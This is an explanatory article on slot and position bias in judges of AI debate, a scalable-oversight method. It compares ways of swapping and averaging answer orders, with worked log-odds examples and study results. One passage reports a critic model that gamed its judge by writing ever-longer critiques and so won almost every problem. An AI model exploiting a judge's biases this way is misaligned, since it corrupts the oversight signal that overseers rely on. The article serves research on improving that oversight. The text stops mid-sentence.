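# Swapping Sides and Randomizing Order to Correct Biased Debate Judges

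## What is a debate judge, and what does it mean for one to favour a position?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems defend opposing answers to the same question and attack each other's arguments. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, then picks one of the answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Developers train AI systems largely on ratings of their outputs, and these ratings become unreliable when the rater can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. Debate makes the rater's job easier because an opponent with a strong incentive to find mistakes points them out. This depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, and on the judge deciding by the arguments.

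Judges often favour an answer simply because of where it appears on the page, or because its defender spoke first or last. Experimenters respond by randomizing the order, or by having the judge decide each debate twice with the places swapped.

"Debate" also refers to a different technique, in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish it from the kind discussed here, in which the participants argue and a separate judge decides.

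### What the verdict is for

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an early version with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Each debate concerned a question about a science-fiction story, with one correct and one incorrect answer. Only the debaters had read the story, and each defended a randomly assigned answer. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns, and could show the judge short passages from the story. The judge chose when to end the debate and reported a probability for each answer. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could measure the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions.

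More recent results with AI debaters are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people picked the true one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Most of the weaker models that served as judges made no comparable gain, and some became less accurate.

The verdict can also serve as a reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one copy of a model write a solution to a mathematics problem and another copy criticize it. A weaker model, which they did not train, then voted eight times on whether the solution should win. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then made the solver and the critic better at whatever had won them votes.

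An unfair judge distorts the result when its verdicts are used to measure the accuracy of debate, and changes what the debaters learn when its verdicts are used to train them.

### One debate in two orders

For example, a judge with no map might be asked whether Rome or New York lies further north. The correct answer is Rome, by a little more than one degree of latitude.

Rome's debater opens by saying that Rome lies close to the 42nd parallel and New York just short of the 41st. New York's debater opens by arguing that places get colder towards the pole, and that January in New York hovers around freezing while lemons ripen outdoors in Rome. Neither sees the other's opening until both have finished. Then each writes one reply, again without seeing the other's. Rome's debater explains that winds off the sea keep western Europe mild, so winter cold is a poor guide to latitude. New York's debater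 complains that the opponent's whole case is a pair of numbers that the judge can't check.

The judge reads a transcript with Rome as answer A and Rome's speech first in each round, and picks Rome.

The experimenter now swaps the positions of the two answers. New York becomes answer A and its speeches come first, but the wording stays the same apart from the labels. (There are other ways to swap the sides, such as running a new debate, and they do not all balance the same thing.) The judge reads the new transcript and picks New York, even though the arguments are the same and Rome is still farther north.

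A slot is the place an answer and its debater occupy, either first or second in the transcript, with the label A or B. Slot bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer is in a particular slot. The judge above favours the first slot, but many real judges favour the second. A flip is a pair of verdicts, like the pair above, in which the judge picks different answers in the two orders. A single flip is weak evidence of slot bias, because a model that samples its words can also change its verdict by chance.

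Content bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of a feature that is unrelated to its truth and stays the same whichever slot the answer is in. Common examples are length, tone and fit with what the judge already believed. In the invented debate, many people picture Rome as a warm southern city, and that picture counts against Rome in either slot.

Content bias is easy to find in practice. When Kenton and colleagues first trained their critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Human judges can be biased too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 participants AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches contained padding, needless jargon, a logical fallacy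 or a repeated appeal to facts from the opening. These treatments moved verdicts towards the treated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers treated the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift did not arise because the treated side was right more often. However, they kept only treated debates that had swayed at least one model judge in a preliminary test, so the figure applies to rhetoric already selected for its persuasiveness.

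### A small model of the judge

A scale on which these influences add up makes it easier to describe how they combine. Probabilities are awkward for this because a judge who is already 95% likely to pick Rome can't become 20 percentage points more likely to do so.

Log-odds avoid the problem because they have no upper or lower limit, so one influence can always be added to another. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.75 means odds of three to one and log-odds of about 1.10. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.25 has log-odds of about −1.10.

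Call one of the two answers X. The model is then:

- when X is first, the log-odds of choosing X are *t* + *c* + *b*;
- when X is second, the log-odds of choosing X are *t* + *c* − *b*.

Here *t* is the merit of the case for X, as an unbiased judge would weigh it against the case for the other answer. Merit is a property of the arguments, so *t* can be negative even when X is true, if X is poorly defended. Content bias is *c*, which is positive when it helps X. Slot bias is *b*, which is positive when the judge favours the first slot and negative when the judge favours the second. Exchanging the slots reverses the sign of *b* and does not change the other two terms.

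The logistic function turns log-odds L back into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Suppose that in the Rome debate *t* is 0.8, *c* is −0.3 and *b* is 0.9. With Rome first, the log-odds are 1.4 and the judge picks Rome with probability 0.80. With Rome second, the log-odds are −0.4 and the probability drops to 0.40. Without slot bias, the probability would be 0.62 in either order.

Slot bias of a given size *b* affects the judge's choices most in close debates. If *b* is 1 and the rest of the sum is 0, the judge picks X 73% of the time when X is first and 27% when it is second, a gap of 46 points. If the rest of the sum is 4, the figures are 99% and 95%. A judge can therefore have a strong lean that hardly shows on easy questions.

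*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for models that compare pairs of texts, and proves that someone who sees only one order can't separate the judge's lean from the quality of the answer. Log-odds of 1.4 might come from a strong case before a fair judge, or from a modest case in a slot the judge favours. With both orders, the slot's effect can be calculated. Half the difference between 1.4 and −0.4 is 0.9, which is *b*, and half their sum is 0.5, which is *t* + *c*. How that 0.5 divides between merit and content bias remains unknown.

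This simplified model treats a judge's lean as one fixed number that is added to everything else, whatever the question. The measurements below suggest that real judges don't fit the model exactly, but it is good enough to show what swapping places can and can't do.

### Why a fixed order misleads

Suppose an experimenter stores each question with the correct answer first and keeps that order in every transcript. A judge who always picks the first answer, without reading the debate, would score 100%. The same judge would score 0% if the correct answer were always second, and 50%, the same as random guessing, if it were first in half the debates.

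Judges with a less extreme bias are probably more dangerous, because their results are less obviously wrong. Suppose every question in a test resembled the Rome debate, with the same three numbers. The judge would score 80% if the correct answer always came first, which looks like a success for debate, and 40% if it always came second, which is worse than tossing a coin. A reader could not tell from either score alone that the order had produced it.

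The slot also affects rewards. If a debater's reward is the judge's probability of choosing its answer, the debater arguing for Rome gets 0.80 in the first slot and 0.40 in the second for identical speeches.

### How strongly recent judges lean

Several groups measured slot bias in language models in 2026 by swapping the places of two texts. The models judged pairs of separate responses, with no rebuttals and no last word, so the results are at best a rough guide to how the same models would judge a debate transcript.

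Zhang and colleagues had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders, and the effect of order varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot. Its *b*, converted to the scale used here, was about −4.7, so ties aside, it would choose the first of two equally good summaries about once in 110 attempts. Order had some effect on 908 of its comparisons. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot, with a *b* of about −1.1, or a 24% chance of choosing the first of two equal summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral, with a *b* of about −0.2 and a margin of uncertainty that included zero.

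Other studies instead report how often a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts and the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0%. Among the eight judges audited, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often, but every judge changed some.

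*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the largest figures. Eight leading models compared pairs of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. On average, the models changed their verdict on which response was better in 31.4% of cases when the order was swapped, and even the most consistent model did so in 24.4%. These rates are higher because the responses in each pair were nearly identical, which is when slot bias can affect verdicts most, and because the test counted a change from a tie to a preference as an error. Not every error reflects a lean towards one slot. When asked which version it preferred overall, GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean in either direction, yet between 13% and 23% of its verdicts on that question changed after the swap. Most of the other models leaned towards the second slot, and Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first.

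However, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested as judges. This need not conflict with the earlier findings, because the bias depends on what is tested. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 models and found that position bias varied significantly with the judge and the task, and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two responses. A figure from one model on one set of texts is therefore a poor guide to another model, or to the same model on closer pairs, so anyone running a debate experiment has to measure their own judge's bias.

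Liu and colleagues offer some evidence from human judges of actual debates. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If speaking order produced that whole gap, *b* would be about 0.45 in favour of the first speaker. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two and second in the other two. Accuracy on individual stories ranged from 29% to 72%, so an unlucky split of easy and hard stories could account for much of the difference. No participant read any of the stories with the speaking order reversed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences in difficulty between the stories.

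## Which exchange balances which bias?

In the Rome debate, the experimenter did a presentation swap, exchanging the two slots in a finished transcript and having the judge read the same speeches again. Researchers also use the word "swap" for at least three other operations. A label swap exchanges the letters A and B and leaves every speech in its place. A re-run swap produces a new debate on the same question, with the slots or the speaking order exchanged. An assignment swap, used in debates between two different models, has the models exchange the answers they defend.

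These operations balance different influences on the verdict. An experimenter balances an influence by letting it help both sides equally often.

| Exchange | What stays the same | What changes | What it balances | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation swap | Every speech, and who defends which answer | The place and label of each answer | Slot bias | Content bias, luck in the speeches, differences in debating skill |
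| Label swap | Every speech and its place | The letters A and B | Preference for a letter | Preference for a place, and everything a presentation swap leaves |
| Re-run swap | The question, and who defends which answer | The slots or speaking order, and the wording of the speeches | Slot bias, and any help a debater gets from the speaking order | Content bias, differences in debating skill |
| Assignment swap | The question and the two answers | Who defends which answer, and so the speeches | The advantage of having the easier answer to defend | Slot bias, unless the slots also change in the right way |

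### Rearranging a finished transcript

Researchers used this check on model judges before they applied it to debate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) swapped the order of two chatbots' answers and measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same. Most of the judges favoured the first answer.

The best-known use in debate is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debates were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the correct answer to a question and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Each debate had three rounds, and the debaters wrote their speeches at the same time in each round.

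Model judges then read every transcript twice. In the original version, answer 1 had the letter A, and the argument for it came first in each round under the name "Debater A". In the swapped version, answer 2 had that letter, name and position instead. The exchange therefore moved the answers, their letters and the speeches together, but kept the wording of the arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, report from private correspondence that Khan's team always put the correct answer first when they judged a debate only once. Without a second reading with the answers swapped, any bias towards the first answer would have inflated the judges' accuracy.

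A presentation swap only works if every speech makes sense in either slot. A speech that refers to "Debater B's mistake" becomes wrong when the debaters trade labels. Khan and colleagues avoided this by leaving the letters and the opponent's name out of the debaters' instructions. They also point out that names like Alice and Bob would make swapping harder, because the speeches might contain "his" and "her". Each debater saw the transcript with its own arguments first, whichever slot it would later occupy.

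They could not do the same for interactive debates, in which the judge comments between rounds. Human judges often refer to a debater by name or letter in their comments, and the debaters then respond to those comments. For their human trials, the researchers used a re-run swap, in which they ran these debates twice, once in each position.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used models as judges in legal cases and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Eight of the models significantly favoured one position. Three favoured the first party, including Gemini 3 Pro, and five favoured the second, including Claude Haiku with and without extended reasoning. The direction of the bias differed even between two sizes of the same model, with Qwen3-8B favouring the first party and Qwen3-32B the second.

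A presentation swap is the cleanest way to measure slot bias because the speeches are identical in both readings. But it can't correct for chance differences in the quality of the speeches. If Rome's debater happened to write a poor reply, the judge sees that reply in both readings.

### Is it the letter or the place?

A presentation swap changes an answer's letter and position together, so it can't show whether the judge favors a letter or a position. Khan and colleagues considered using GPT-4-Base, a model without the usual chat training, to get better confidence estimates, but found that it always predicted A. It may have preferred the letter A or whichever answer came first, and its answers would look the same either way.

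Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested the two preferences separately in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used about 1,300 debates between people on debate.org, each with one side for a motion (Pro) and one against it (Con). The judge saw a label before every speech and a final instruction to name the winner by label. The researchers varied which label each side had and, separately, which label came first in the final instruction. The speeches stayed in their original order, so "place" here means place in the instruction, not in the debate.

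Both models were biased toward the letter B. When the two sides exchanged the letters A and B, GPT-3.5 chose B both times in 178 debates and A both times in 59. GPT-4 chose B both times in 36 debates and A both times in 4. The labels 1 and −1 had a much larger effect on GPT-3.5, which chose −1 both times in 556 debates and 1 both times in 33. It showed very little bias between M and N, which people don't usually read as a ranking.

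Both models also favored whichever label came second in the instruction. The researchers compared verdicts when Pro's label always came first with verdicts when the order was random. With the letters A and B as labels, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 111 debates. Randomizing the order switched 86 of those verdicts from Con to Pro and 25 from Pro to Con. For GPT-4, the numbers were 54 and 6. The usual instruction to answer "A or B" therefore favored side B through both its letter and its position.

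Label swaps need labels that carry no information. Liu, Liu and He also tried calling the Pro side "Con" and the Con side "Pro". In 581 debates, GPT-4 chose the label "Con" both before and after the swap. This result is hard to interpret because the speeches make it obvious which side is which, and the swapped labels contradict them.

To separate the two preferences fully, an experimenter can show each answer in both places with both letters, which makes four conditions. In the model of the judge from the previous section, this means splitting the slot bias *b* into two parts. Let *f* be the help an answer gets from coming first and *a* the help it gets from the letter A, so that *b* = *f* + *a* in an ordinary transcript, where A comes first. Rome's merit and content bias added up to 0.5, and *b* was 0.9. Suppose that *f* is 1.2 and *a* is −0.3, so the judge likes the first place and slightly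 dislikes the letter A. Rome's chances are then:

- first, with the letter A: log-odds of 1.4, or 80%;
- first, with the letter B: log-odds of 2.0, or 88%;
- second, with the letter A: log-odds of −1.0, or 27%;
- second, with the letter B: log-odds of −0.4, or 40%.

An ordinary presentation swap compares only the 80% with the 40%, so it recovers only the total of the two effects, 0.9. Keeping Rome first and changing its letter gives the effect of the letter, *a*, which is half of 1.4 − 2.0, or −0.3. Moving Rome while keeping its letter A gives the effect of the place, *f*, which is half of 1.4 − (−1.0), or 1.2. Three conditions would be enough if the two effects simply added up, but the fourth is needed to check whether they do.

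This extra work is unnecessary for balancing an experiment, since a presentation swap balances the letter and the place at the same time, but it matters for repairing the judge. Replacing A and B with neutral labels, for example, helps only if the judge is biased toward one of the letters, and even then it can make the verdicts more biased. If a judge favors the first place and the letter B equally strongly, the two biases cancel in an ordinary transcript, and neutral labels would remove only the letter bias.

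In at least one recent case, the bias came mainly from position rather than from the letters. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a Qwen model that chose the best image from a small set, and replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order. The model still chose the first image 51.8% of the time; an even spread would have been 27.8%. Choosing an image is very different from judging a debate, but the result is a good reason to test a new set of labels before relying on it.

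### Running the debate again

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied debates on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. One debater, Alice, always defended the first answer, and the other, Bob, always defended the second. Alice's speech always came before Bob's in the transcript. To judge a question in both orders, the researchers swapped the answers and generated a new debate, whereas Khan's team would have rearranged the existing one.

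Each debater's instructions included its own name and its opponent's, so a speech could easily contain "Alice" or "Bob". Rearranging these transcripts would have meant finding and changing every name. A new debate avoids that problem but introduces new arguments.

This makes a flip harder to interpret. The slots or chance in the judge's sampling might still have caused it, but now one debater might also have argued better the second time.

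Suppose the experimenter re-runs the Rome debate with New York in the first slot. This time New York's debater forgets to mention the lemons, which raises the sum of merit and content bias from 0.5 to 1.1 in Rome's favour. The slot bias is still 0.9 but now favours New York, so the log-odds are 0.2 and the judge picks Rome 55% of the time. Half the difference between the two runs' log-odds, 1.4 and 0.2, is 0.6. An experimenter who took this for the slot bias would underestimate it by a third.

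Over many questions, luck of this kind evens out, so a set of re-runs can still give a good estimate of the average slot bias, but only if the debaters argue equally well from both slots. Otherwise, the estimate combines the judge's bias with any difference in how well the debaters argue from each slot.

Re-runs suit a researcher deciding whether to use debate, because they cover the whole procedure, including how the debaters write in each position and how much their speeches vary between attempts. A presentation swap is better for studying the judge alone. In experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judging both orders had no significant effect on mean accuracy compared with a single random order.

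### Making the debaters trade answers

The three exchanges so far concern a judge who favours a slot. Khan and colleagues used an assignment swap for a different problem, finding out which of two models is the better debater.

Two models, D₁ and D₂, debate *N* questions, each with two possible answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂. D₁ always defends *a*₁. Its win rate, ω₁, is the fraction of the *N* questions on which the judge picks *a*₁. The comparison is unfair if *a*₁ is usually easier to defend, because a mediocre debater with the correct answers might beat a better one defending the wrong ones.

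The remedy is to repeat the match with the answers exchanged and average D₁'s two win rates to get ω̄₁. If ω̄₁ is above one half, D₁ is the more persuasive debater. For example, if D₁ wins 70% of the debates with the easier answers and 45% with the harder ones, ω̄₁ is 57.5%. D₁ is then somewhat more persuasive than D₂, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears from the 70% win rate alone.

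Khan and colleagues then turned these averages into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the two ratings are E₁ and E₂, they satisfy

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

This is the same logistic function in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and D₁'s 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 53 points. The researchers built 20 debaters from four models, using various methods of selecting or revising arguments, and rated them this way.

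The average is designed to remove the advantage of defending the correct answer, and that advantage is the reason for using debate. The same experiments found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. This effect should be excluded when rating the debaters but must be kept when measuring the judge's accuracy. To measure accuracy, the researchers had copies of the same model debate each other, so swapping their assignments would change nothing.

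An assignment swap does not necessarily remove slot bias either. Let *s* be D₁'s advantage in skill, *d* the advantage of defending *a*₁, and *b* the advantage of the first slot, all in log-odds. If *a*₁ always stays in the first slot, D₁'s log-odds of winning are *s* + *d* + *b* when it defends *a*₁ and *s* − *d* − *b* when it defends *a*₂. These average to *s*, so the comparison between the debaters is fair. But *a*₁ is in the first slot both times, so if it is always the correct answer, slot bias still affects the judge's accuracy.

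Now suppose D₁ always stays in the first slot, as Alice does, and the debaters swap answers. D₁'s log-odds are *s* + *d* + *b* before the swap and *s* − *d* + *b* after it. Their average is *s* + *b*, so the judge's preference for the first slot looks like skill on D₁'s part. Accuracy is balanced, though, because each answer has been in both slots.

Balancing both biases at once requires running each debate under both side assignments and judging each transcript in both orders. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, did this with four models and 145 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. Each of the six possible pairs of models debated every question under both assignments, and the judge read each transcript in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question.

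Even this design leaves some content bias in the ratings. If the judge favors long speeches and D₁ tends to write them, D₁ benefits whichever answer it defends, which raises its rating.

### When one speech answers another

The 24 verdicts came from simultaneous debates, in which the debaters write each round without seeing the opponent's speech in that round. Carro and colleagues also ran sequential debates, in which the second debater reads the first debater's speech before replying. They did not exchange the speeches in these debates, because the result would have been incoherent.

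In the Rome debate, for example, the debaters wrote their openings at the same time, so neither opening refers to the other and the judge can read them in either order. The second-round replies refer only to the openings, so exchanging the speeches within each round never puts a reply before the speech it answers.

Suppose instead that New York's debater had read Rome's opening first and begun by complaining that the judge couldn't check those two numbers. After a presentation swap, the judge would read this complaint before seeing any numbers. If the judge then turned against New York, the cause might be the confusing transcript rather than the slot.

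New York's debater also wrote its speech knowing what Rome's had said, which gave it an advantage over Rome's debater. Moving the speeches around on the page would not remove that advantage, even with careful editing.

A re-run swap can balance this advantage. Rome's debater opens one debate and New York's opens the other, so each side replies in every round and has the last word in one of the two debates. This balances both the judge's preference for a place in the order and the benefit of having seen the opponent's speech, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Carro and colleagues used this swap as their substitute, alternating which model opened.

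In their sequential debates, one model picked the answer it preferred and the other had to defend the opposite. The models then debated again, with the other one choosing. If they preferred opposite answers, each defended the same answer both times, so they never swapped assignments. An experimenter who also wants to balance the assignment has to decide which answer each model defends.

Some smaller exchanges still work with sequential transcripts. The experimenter can exchange neutral labels, or change which answer comes first in the question and in the final instruction. Liu, Liu and He did essentially this with the debates from debate.org, which were sequential. To study the effect of speaking last, they had to compare different debates, some ending with Pro and others with Con. Both models favoured the side that spoke last.

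### When the two sides have different jobs

All these exchanges assume that the two sides have the same job, each defending an answer that could win, but in some newer forms of debate they don't. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The judge decides only whether the proposer's solution is correct. The critic has no solution of its own, and because it is free to agree, both participants can win or both can lose.

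A proposer might submit a program, and the critic might object that it fails on an empty list. If the experimenter puts the objection in the proposer's slot, the judge has to decide whether "it fails on an empty list" correctly solves the programming problem, which makes no sense.

The experimenter could have the two models exchange jobs instead, but the new proposer would then write a different program. The judge's two verdicts would be about different programs, which might both be correct or both be incorrect, so comparing the verdicts would not show whether the judge has a slot bias.

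In these debates the proposer and the critic write their speeches at the same time in each round, so an experimenter could still put either speech first. That would balance a judge's preference for the first or second speech in a round. It would not balance a general tendency to accept or reject proposals, because the judge rules on the proposal in either order.

When the judges saw only the proposed solution, Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen judge in the strongest Qwen pairing accepted too many wrong solutions, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. Also showing them the critic's opening judgment lowered the Qwen judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 35 percentage points and raised Opus 4.5's acceptance rate for correct ones by 33.

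Since no exchange can balance these tendencies, Elasky and colleagues chose a score that makes them visible. They calculated separate F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" and averaged the two. The F1 score for "correct" combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average 0.41.

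## When does averaging over the two orders cancel the bias?

The Rome judge's log-odds are 1.4 in one order and −0.4 in the other. Averaging them gives 0.5 and cancels the slot bias. Averaging has a similar effect on any score that depends on the order, even if the judge doesn't fit the additive model.

Let *S*₁ be the score that answer X gets in the first slot and *S*₂ its score in the second. Define

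*E* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂)/2 and *O* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

The scores from the two orders can be written as *S*₁ = *E* + *O* and *S*₂ = *E* − *O*, where *E* stays the same when the slots are exchanged and *O* changes sign. Averaging the two scores therefore removes *O* completely and leaves *E* unchanged. The score can be log-odds, a probability, a reward or a count of votes.

In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, the side with the added rhetoric won 67% of verdicts when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, so *E* is 58.5% and *O* is 8.5 percentage points. Averaging over the speaking order removes the 8.5 points, but that side still wins 58.5% of the time because content bias is part of *E*.

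*E* is less certain to equal the score a judge without slot bias would have given. Whether it does depends on how the experimenter collected the two scores and on the scale used to average them.

### What the two orders must have in common

Both orders have to be equally likely. If X is first with probability π, its expected score is

π*S*₁ + (1 − π)*S*₂ = *E* + (2π − 1)*O*.

The second term is zero only when π is one half. If Rome came first in 60% of readings, a fifth of *O* would remain, and the judge would pick Rome 64% of the time instead of 60%.

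The order also has to be independent of which answer is true. A dataset in which "yes" comes first half the time can still put the correct answer first in 80% of its transcripts. With the Rome judge's probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40, accuracy would then be 72%.

Slot bias may not cancel even if the correct answer comes first in exactly half the debates. Suppose *b* is 1, and merit and content bias add up to 4 on half the questions, which are easy, and to 0 on the other half, which are hard. Averaged over both orders, accuracy is 74%. If the correct answer comes first on every easy question and second on every hard one, accuracy is 63%. With the opposite arrangement, it is 84%. The results differ because slot bias affects accuracy far more on the hard questions. Tossing a coin separately for each question prevents any systematic link between order and difficulty, although a small experiment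 can still get an unlucky split.

Liu and colleagues' experiment used only four stories. Among the 72 participants who read debates without any added rhetoric, 75% were right when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 32% were right when that debater spoke second. Averaging the two gives 53.5%, but this cancels the first-speaker advantage only if the two stories in which the accuser spoke first were about as hard, and as sensitive to order, as the other two.

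The speeches must be the same in both orders, or at least come from the same distribution. A presentation swap of a simultaneous debate meets this condition exactly. A re-run swap meets it on average if the debaters argue equally well from both slots. If they don't, let X's merit be *t*₁ when its debater has the first slot and *t*₂ when it has the second. The log-odds then average to (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2 + *c*. The judge's slot bias still cancels, but the merit term is now an average over two different kinds of debate.

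Finally, the judge's second reading must not depend on its first. Suppose a model reads both versions of the Rome debate in one conversation, starting with the version that puts Rome first, and repeats its first answer in the second reading. It picks Rome 80% of the time in the first reading, so it does the same in the second. The average is also 80%, so averaging removes none of the slot bias.

Memory can also push a judge the other way. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in sequence within a single context, and repeated this with 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the fitted models included effects from up to three decisions back. A debate judge that leaned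 away from its previous verdict, as Gemini did, would change its verdict on the second reading more often than its slot bias alone would explain.

Starting a new conversation for each reading keeps a model's first reading from affecting its second. Human judges can't deliberately forget the first reading, so an experimenter should give the two orders to different people.

### Averaging log-odds or averaging probabilities

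When these conditions hold and the judge fits the additive model, averaging the log-odds gives

½[(*t* + *c* + *b*) + (*t* + *c* − *b*)] = *t* + *c*.

This is exactly the log-odds of the same judge without slot bias. Averaging the probabilities gives something else. Take a debate in which X is the better answer, with *t* = 0.5 and *c* = 0:

| Slot bias *b* | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Mean of the probabilities | Mean of the log-odds, converted to a probability |
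|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% | 62.2% |

Averaging the probabilities removes the favouritism between slots. If the two answers were equally good, each would win half the time whatever the value of *b*. But averaging also pulls the result towards one half, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. For a judge without slot bias, a merit of 0.5 raises X's chances from 50% to 62.2%, a gain of 12.2 points. When *b* is 3, the slot nearly determines the verdict, so the same merit raises X's chances only from 95.3% to 97.1% in the first slot and from 4.7% to 7.6% in the second, an average gain of 2.3 points.

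Counting correct verdicts averages probabilities, whether or not the experimenter intends it. Random order therefore makes the third judge's measured accuracy fair. It cancels the bias in expectation, but it doesn't restore the accuracy the judge lost to the bias.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that, in this model, whenever the judge has some slot bias and the two answers are not equally strong, the averaged probability is closer to one half than the probability without slot bias, but stays on the same side of one half. If the experimenter knows the judge's probabilities in each order, both scales therefore give the same winner, but they differ in how decisive the win appears.

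Keeping those probabilities can improve accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models compare pairs of responses in both orders, with ties allowed. One procedure reached a verdict in each order and then combined the two verdicts, while another averaged the probabilities from both orders and then picked the most likely verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging the probabilities raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, a similar set with human votes. If the judge gives one response a 95% probability of being better in one order and the other response 55% in the reverse order, the average favors the first response, but combining only the verdicts ignores how strong each preference was.

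Averaging log-odds has a practical weakness, because they approach positive or negative infinity as a probability approaches 1 or 0, so a single overconfident reading can dominate the average. If a judge gives one side a 99.9% chance of winning in one order and 30% in the other, averaging the log-odds gives 95%, while averaging the probabilities gives 65%. Wang and colleagues found that models spread their probability less across the possible verdicts when they wrote out their reasoning first, and GPT-4o's spread almost vanished when it ranked pairs this way. Its stated probability then mostly reflects the one line of reasoning it happened to write. Repeated sampling gives a better estimate, but eight votes out of eight still give infinite log-odds unless the experimenter applies a correction, such as adding half a vote to each side.

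Averaging also recovers *t* + *c* exactly only if slot bias is additive in log-odds. For example, a judge might ignore the speeches and pick the first slot 40% of the time, and otherwise pick X with probability 0.70. It would then choose X 82% of the time when X is in the first slot and 42% when X is in the second. Averaging the probabilities gives 62% and averaging the log-odds gives 64.5%, both below the 70% rate at which the judge picks X when it doesn't ignore the speeches.

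Easy questions help distinguish the two kinds of judge. An additive slot bias hardly shows on them, whereas the inattentive judge has a 40-point gap on every question. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap, which is evidence against a purely inattentive judge but doesn't establish that the additive model is exact.

The choice of scale affects assignment swaps too. Khan's team averaged a debater's win rates before converting them to an Elo rating. Suppose a debater wins 95% of debates with the easier answers and 20% with the harder ones. The average is again 57.5%, which is a lead of 53 Elo points. If all the questions are alike, averaging the log-odds instead gives a lead of 135 points. In that case, averaging the win rates first understates the debater's lead in skill by more than half, because the easier answers give such a large advantage.

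### How much sensitivity the judge loses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out the size of this loss for models that compare pairs of responses. They use "sensitivity" to mean how strongly a judge reacts to a difference in quality, given by the number that multiplies the quality gap on the log-odds scale. Researchers use sensitivity estimates to decide how much weight to give each judge's verdicts in a ranking and which judges to drop.

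Let *D* be the judge's probability of choosing the first slot minus its probability of choosing the second when the two answers are equally good. In the additive model, *D* = tanh(*b*/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that runs from −1 to 1. Near equal merit, averaging the probabilities over the two orders multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by

1 − *D*².

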